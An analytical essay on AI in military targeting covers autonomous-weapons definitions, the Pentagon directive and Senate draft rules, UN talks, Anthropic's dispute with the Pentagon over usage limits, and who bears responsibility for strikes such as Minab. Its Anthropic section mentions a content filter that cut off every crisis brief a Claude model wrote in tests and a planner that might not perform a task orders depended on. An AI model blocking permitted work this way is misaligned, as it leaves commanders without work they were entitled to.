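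Just Security argued in July 2026 that the Pentagon's rush to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. There is a good case for keeping the basic test, which depends on who selects the target and not on any particular technology. But the test classifies only the weapon, so if a language model picks a vehicle out of 400 photographs and a captain taps "approve", the missile counts as semi-autonomous, however little the captain contributed. An update could extend review to software that nominates targets.

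The Pentagon is already revising the directive. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president had directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum signed that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua that relays the Washington Post's reporting. By late September the government had not published a new version.

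### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress may put part of the policy into law, and a defense secretary could not then change that part alone. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its action, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would also have to keep records of how it selected targets.

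Two of these requirements would be hard to apply at the river. An operator can't terminate anything on a jammed aircraft, so the Pentagon would have to decide whether a time limit counts as a method of termination. Records of a language model's reasoning are also of limited use if they consist of its own explanations. Logs of what it received, what it proposed and what the captain saw would be more reliable.

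The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to do. A central database would record failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against an adaptive enemy, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Arms Control Today notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons.

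The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the US military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. A memo of 30 November set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead it. Vincent reports that setting up such a command requires an act of Congress, but that under the memo the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass legislation.

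The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones do. The mission statement Vincent quotes doesn't cover what the machines may decide. The Senate committee's draft includes a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems, responsible for doctrine and joint training. A command with that role could write a standard form of delegation, so that captains in different services wouldn't each have to invent their own.

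### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its expert group moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control" towards "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes debate over what the new phrase meant, even as 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

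The phrase is appealing because a ship's missile defence and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision. But any government can claim that its own level of supervision was appropriate, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the American directive has the same weakness. A treaty could make the phrase more precise by requiring every authorisation to state an area, a time limit and a class of target.

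ICRC (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, called the July draft's definition of an autonomous weapon "workable and principled". *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the draft in the last 15 hours of talks in September and removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that they also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

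These accounts all come from one Washington Post story, which relied on three unnamed people and on documents the paper had seen. In the Xinhua version, the meeting took place with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The US and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up.

Several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's own directive. Their deletion may indicate what the revised directive will leave out. But the US could equally have been willing to follow these rules at home while opposing them in a treaty, since a government can change its own policy whenever it likes.

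The CCW expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group describes such a weapon as any set of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, and kill, without an operator intervening. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the new wording may cover equipment that only has the potential to contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to review the legality of that equipment.

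The captain's camera scouts, for example, carry no weapons, but their reports help to identify targets for the armed aircraft. The definition also depends on what the system can do, not what its commander permits. If the aircraft's software could select targets and fire by itself, the system would be covered even though the captain's order forbids it to do so.

After the session, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough to start negotiations. The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November was supposed to decide whether to start them. One campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law was enough.

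*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became a proposal for a "framework protocol", then for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 02:00 the text still included "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 03:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference was gone.

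The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide only after the drafting whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Red Cross's view is more convincing because the US and Russia can still block a binding text in 2028, as they did in 2026. Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

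### Chinese and British policy

In 2018 China announced support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper that year defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would have had little effect. To qualify, a weapon had to operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria "technologically and logically implausible". No army would want a weapon it couldn't stop, and the captain's aircraft would fall outside the ban simply because their authority ends at 05:00.

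In 2022 China told the UN group that it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which people must be able to suspend at any time. Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than American policy and would rule out an aircraft that continues an approved strike after jamming cuts its link. But China stated it in a position paper, not an operating rule, so it doesn't show what Chinese commanders are allowed to delegate.

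Britain's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. British policy therefore allows the kind of written delegation that the captain would need during jamming. The UN group's December 2025 draft is compatible with this, since a weapon could still count as autonomous when a person had set the parameters for its targets. An autonomous weapon can be under adequate control if its limits are tight enough.

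### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

So far the limits on a commander's delegation have come from her superiors, her government or international law. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried to add a limit as a supplier by seeking assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute had practical as well as legal stakes because Claude was already running inside the Maven targeting software when the war with Iran began.

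The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them in the chain of command decide how a country fights within the law, and they answer for it. If a supplier could forbid a lawful use, an unelected company could veto part of an operation. The captain would also be in serious trouble if she learned at 04:30 that her planner would not perform a task her orders depended on.

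In Anthropic's favour, the maker of a system usually knows more than the buyer about where it fails. Aircraft manufacturers set speed and weight limits, and no one regards those as interference with command. A company can also choose what to sell, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from another supplier. The aircraft comparison supports limits based on reliability better than it supports limits on surveillance, because the objection to surveillance is moral and better engineering wouldn't remove it.

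How a limit affects a commander depends on its form. If the limit is a contract term, she knows in advance what she can't delegate, so she can plan around it or use another product. A restriction built into the model may surprise her. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, for example, a content filter cut off every brief that one Claude model wrote for a crisis scenario. A supplier's power to change the model later is the hardest form for a military to accept, because the model she delegates to might behave differently from the one she tested.

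On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company asked on 13 October for a rehearing by all the appeals court's judges. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

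Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier that insists on limits. Neither ruling obliges a company to sell its model without them, so a future supplier could still ask for the same terms and risk losing the business. If units ran models they controlled, as Nichols proposes, the supplier could no longer change a model after delivery. The army would then have to find the model's failures itself, and a contract could still restrict what commanders used it for.

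## Who is responsible for a delegated decision

An order can specify exactly what a machine may do and still leave open who is responsible when someone dies. Suppose a major at a division headquarters receives 30 strike recommendations from an AI system in ten minutes. His general has set this pace, which leaves the major 20 seconds for each. The eleventh target is a farm lorry that the software has mislabelled as a rocket launcher. The major approves the strike, and a missile kills the family in the lorry.

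"Who is responsible for those deaths?" could mean any of four questions. The 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how different their answers can be.

| Question | What it depends on | After the Belgrade bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | Whose acts or omissions made a difference | Officials mistook the embassy for an arms agency, partly because databases were out of date |
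| Who is morally to blame? | Who could have known better and acted differently | The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others |
| Who is criminally liable? | Whether a prosecutor can prove every element of a crime, including the state of mind | The US prosecuted nobody |
| Which state must answer? | Whose forces or officials acted | The US paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured |

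The CIA's penalties show whom the agency blamed, but not necessarily who deserved blame. A state is responsible for breaches of the law of war by its armed forces, so China did not have to prove which American was at fault.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their reasoning is roughly this:

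1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. Some autonomous machines act in ways that neither their makers nor their commanders can foresee or control.
3. The machine can't take the blame, because nothing anyone does to it would count as punishment.
4. So when such a machine kills the wrong people, there may be nobody to blame.
5. An army may kill in war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths.
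6. So armies should not let such machines decide whom to kill.

Matthias stops at step 4, and Sparrow goes on to the ban. Sparrow considers the obvious people to blame and rejects each of them. A manufacturer who warns that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target has passed the risk on to the buyer. The commander did not choose that target, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame him for it. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are too young to bear the blame.

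Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas the major approved the strike on the lorry. But if 20 seconds was too short for him to exercise real control, then by step 1 he isn't responsible either. Requiring human approval therefore does not by itself ensure that someone is responsible.

### Answering for what one fields

One reply is that commanders are responsible for the systems they choose to field. A man who lets a dog that bites run loose in a playground is to blame when it bites a child, even though he could not have known which child it would bite. Step 1 is plausible only if foreseeing harm means foreseeing the kind of harm, which commanders can often do from test results.

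Suppose the general knows that 2% of the system's recommendations are wrong and that a 20-second review catches a quarter of the mistakes. Each recommendation then has a 1.5% chance of leading to a wrong strike. Over ten nights with 30 recommendations each, he should expect 4.5 wrong strikes, and the chance of at least one is 99% (1 − 0.985^300). If slower reviews caught 90% of the mistakes, the expected number for the same 300 recommendations would be 0.6. The general can therefore predict that strikes at his pace will probably kill several groups of people by mistake, even though he can't predict that the software will mislabel the lorry.

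This is a strong reply, and Lawfare published a similar argument about the school in Minab, blaming the Defense Department rather than the use of AI in targeting. The reply works less well when the commander has tested a system thoroughly and it then fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. If a sergeant with a good record suddenly shot a civilian, the sergeant would be to blame, though his commander might not be. If a shell with a faulty fuse killed the same civilian, people would probably call it an accident.

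As far as blame is concerned, a machine is more like an artillery fuse than a sergeant. Step 5 of Sparrow's argument is therefore too strong, because it would also rule out artillery. But armies want machines to do work that sergeants do now, so some deaths that would have been a person's fault will be accidents instead. This is a real loss for the victims' families, but it does not justify a complete ban.

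### Sharing the blame

Another reply is that several people can share responsibility without any of them being less to blame. If two officers each had the time and information to stop a strike and neither did, both can be fully to blame.

Sharing responsibility works badly when everyone's mistake was small. Suppose an engineer tested the software only in clear weather and said so on page 40 of a report. A staff officer loaded the software without reading that far, the general assumed that somebody had checked, and the major was never told that it hadn't been tested in fog. Each has a partial excuse, and four minor faults together may not give the family of the people in the lorry a satisfying answer.

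Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify and institutionalise existing failures, so looking for one isolated machine error is the wrong approach. This describes well how the harm comes about, but it could become an excuse if nobody asks who built the institution and who could have changed it.

### Command responsibility in law

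Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective command and control. The prosecutor must show that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly, and that he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities for investigation.

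These requirements are demanding even with human troops. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. A majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines because it holds commanders responsible for crimes committed by others. A crime normally requires a guilty state of mind, which software does not have in law. If a targeting system misidentifies a lorry, it has therefore committed no crime that its commander failed to prevent. The duty to punish also makes little sense, because a machine cannot be court-martialled.

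Putting a person between the machine and the weapon helps hold a commander responsible only if that person commits a crime. If a major approves a strike on a lorry he knows is full of civilians, his general might be liable for failing to stop him. But if the major makes an honest mistake, there is no crime for which the general can answer. A system that makes such mistakes more likely can therefore protect both officers from criminal liability.

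A prosecutor could avoid this problem by charging the general for his own conduct. If he sends weapons into a town knowing that they can't tell launchers from lorries, he may be guilty of launching an indiscriminate attack, and the weapons are only the means he used. This route is more promising, but it depends on whether recklessness is enough to convict him. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent one should have seen the risk but didn't.

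Courts have given different answers on whether recklessness is enough for guilt. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and most lawyers read that as excluding recklessness. A general who acted recklessly could therefore be convicted under the tribunal's standard but acquitted under the Rome Statute.

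Even the lower standard requires that the officer saw the risk. The major who trusts the software because of automation bias is careless at most, and so is a general who never asked for the error rates. This gives senior officers an incentive to know as little as possible about how their systems fail.

### The moral crumple zone

While Matthias and Sparrow worried that nobody would be to blame, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

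One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over without warning, in the dark.

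If Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown is right, the tactical director who faced a reprimand was in a similar position, because engineers and commanders had spent years shaping the automatic mode that turned his order into a launch.

According to Futurism, officials told the New York Times that the bombing of the school in Minab was ultimately "human error", regardless of how the target had been selected. The phrase doesn't specify who made the error or what it was. It could easily direct attention to whoever approved the last step, but it could also refer to the people who left the database out of date or cut the staff who checked targets. If it refers to them, it is probably accurate.

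Elish's warning about a common pattern does not excuse every operator. If the major had ten spare minutes and a written warning about fog, but approved the lorry without looking, he would deserve much of the blame. His responsibility depends on whether he could reasonably have done better with the time, information and authority he had.

### Twenty seconds to decide

The major's approval was one cause of the deaths, since no missile would have flown without it. Other causes were the software's label, the general's decision to send 30 recommendations in ten minutes, and the tests that left out fog. Asking who caused the harm therefore produces a long list without showing who was most responsible.

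Moral blame depends on details that a casualty report would probably leave out. If the major knew nothing about the fog problem and had orders to keep up, he deserves little blame. He deserves more if he could have paused the queue but didn't because he didn't want to look slow. The general deserves most of the blame if he knew the error rates and chose the pace anyway. If his staff kept the rates from him, some of his blame shifts to them.

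A criminal case against the major would be weak. He believed he was approving a strike on a launcher, so he did not intend to attack civilians, and he was reckless only if he realised how unreliable the label was. A military court could try him for neglecting his duty to check targets, but his lawyer would point out that nobody could have checked one in 20 seconds. The case against the general would be stronger because he knew the rates.

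Every army that fights for long knows it will hit some wrong targets, but that knowledge alone does not make each attack a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the pace the general set created a risk no reasonable commander would have accepted. The difference between 4.5 and 0.6 expected wrong strikes would be useful evidence, but no treaty sets an acceptable number.

The state's position is simplest. If the strike broke the law because nobody took feasible precautions, the major's country is responsible for it, whether or not anyone goes to prison. If everybody took them and the lorry still looked like a launcher, some governments would say there was no breach. The state might then pay the family voluntarily, without admitting fault.

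### Legal analyses of Minab

The lawyers who have written about the Minab strike mostly agree that it was unlawful but disagree about the state of mind of the people who ordered it. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) finds two separate breaches. The school was not a military target, and officers apparently failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. US doctrine accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, but that defence looks weak when the data was years old, the building could not move and public satellite images showed the playground.

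Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer, doubts that the strike was a war crime, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. He also thinks command responsibility is unlikely to apply. He says Article 28 requires a commander to have known of the violation or "consciously disregarded" clear information about it, but that test applies to civilian superiors, not military commanders. His conclusion is probably still right, since a prosecutor would also have to show that the commander's subordinates committed a crime.

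Marta Bo takes a harder line in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She agrees that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but says that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. In her view, the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those who chose the target did not at least accept the risk of hitting civilians.

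The UN mission also based its finding on recklessness, and Rona notes that it classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack. Amnesty International (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March, subject to confirmation of certain facts, and had called for a war crimes investigation.

Bo's inference goes further than the public evidence supports. An obvious mistake shows that somebody should have noticed it, but recklessness requires that they saw the risk, and careless people miss obvious things. If true, the report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence on Iran would strengthen her case considerably, though a warning about the data in general is weaker evidence than a warning about this building.

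The later missiles could matter more than the first in deciding who is responsible. By Orenstein's account, three missiles hit the compound, and the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first strike. If anyone released the second missile after learning that children were sheltering there, they could not claim an honest mistake. If all three were programmed in advance, investigators would have to ask why nobody planned to reassess the target after the first strike.

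Minab also seems to differ from the major's case in how much time people had. Sources told Semafor that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they did, lack of time excuses them less than it excuses the major. But Semafor also reported that reviewers without older images for comparison had little reason to doubt the label.

The failures involved multiple layers, according to an official quoted by Egypt Independent, so many people contributed to the strike. Orenstein thinks the most realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. The charge covers negligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school. But it applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst who left the record unchanged could not face it. Someone would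 also have to trace the failure to a particular person.

The US is responsible as a state for any breach of the law of armed conflict, whichever person was at fault. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is not suited to giving the public quick legal clarity after attacks that kill civilians. That is fair about individual guilt, because investigators need to know what people believed at the time. It is a weaker excuse for a government that has kept its own findings secret for months.

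### Named owners and useful records

Armies can close some of these gaps before anyone dies, for example by naming an officer to be responsible for each delegation to a machine. That officer would read the test reports, set the pace of recommendations, approve updates and sign for the result. If four people each made a small mistake, one officer would still have had the job of checking how their work fit together. The officer also couldn't easily claim not to know the error rates after signing for them.

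Naming an owner for a system does not make conduct criminal if the law does not already do so. If the army gave the job to a captain with no power to withdraw the system, the captain could also take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. The owner should be senior enough to withdraw the system. They should also formally hand over to a successor when changing posts, since otherwise the recorded owner may be someone who has already left.

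Records mainly help establish causation. The log should contain at least the software version, the data it used and the age of that data, what appeared on the screen, the warnings the officer dismissed, the time available and anything the officer changed. A log that contains only "approved, 04:51" would hurt the major more than having no log, because it would record his part in the deaths and omit everyone else's. A log showing 30 recommendations in ten minutes would lead investigators to the general.

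According to the Asser Institute analysis, some targeting platforms can already flag how recent their data is and prompt further checks. If officers left those settings off, a log could show who made that choice. Bo also suggests audit trails based on blockchain, a type of shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed. This would make tampering easier to detect but would not supply missing entries, and a signed copy of the log held outside the unit would provide much the same protection.

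Records alone can't settle moral questions. An officer who approves 99% of recommendations may be clicking without thinking, or the software may be right 99% of the time. Investigators would need to see how the officer handled recommendations that were wrong, including any that instructors had planted.

### Refusal and outside investigation

Authority to refuse helps most with the crumple zone, because it gives the operator some of the control that people assume he has when they blame him. American soldiers already have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but the major can't tell in 20 seconds whether a strike is lawful. He needs permission to say "not enough time" and stop the queue, without having to prove that a target is civilian or fear for his next promotion.

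An informal right to object isn't enough. By the US government's account of the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an intelligence officer doubted that the building was the Yugoslav arms agency the US meant to hit. He raised his concerns by telephone before the strike, but it went ahead. An objection should block the weapon until someone with more time has reviewed the target.

British targeting doctrine already separates some of these judgements. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that the legal adviser asks whether a strike would comply with international law, while a policy adviser asks whether it should happen at all. Summers argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed, and must redesign it. A right to refuse would be a sensible part of the redesign, though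 a real launcher may fire while the major checks. It also wouldn't help an officer who has no reason for doubt, and who will probably approve the strike if the screen shows a launcher at 95% confidence with no mention of fog.

Independent investigation is the main remedy when a state has to judge its own forces, but independence is a matter of degree. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, who was outside the command responsible, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. His finding may have been right, but an investigator who works for the same department as the forces under review will have trouble convincing the victims' relatives.

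Investigators from outside the country can lack the power to compel answers. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Washington did not answer three letters from the UN mission, which had no power to demand a reply. An investigator appointed by a legislature, with security clearance and the power to demand logs and witnesses, would have a better chance of establishing who knew what. Prosecutors would still have to decide whether to bring charges, and the government would have to decide whether to pay compensation.
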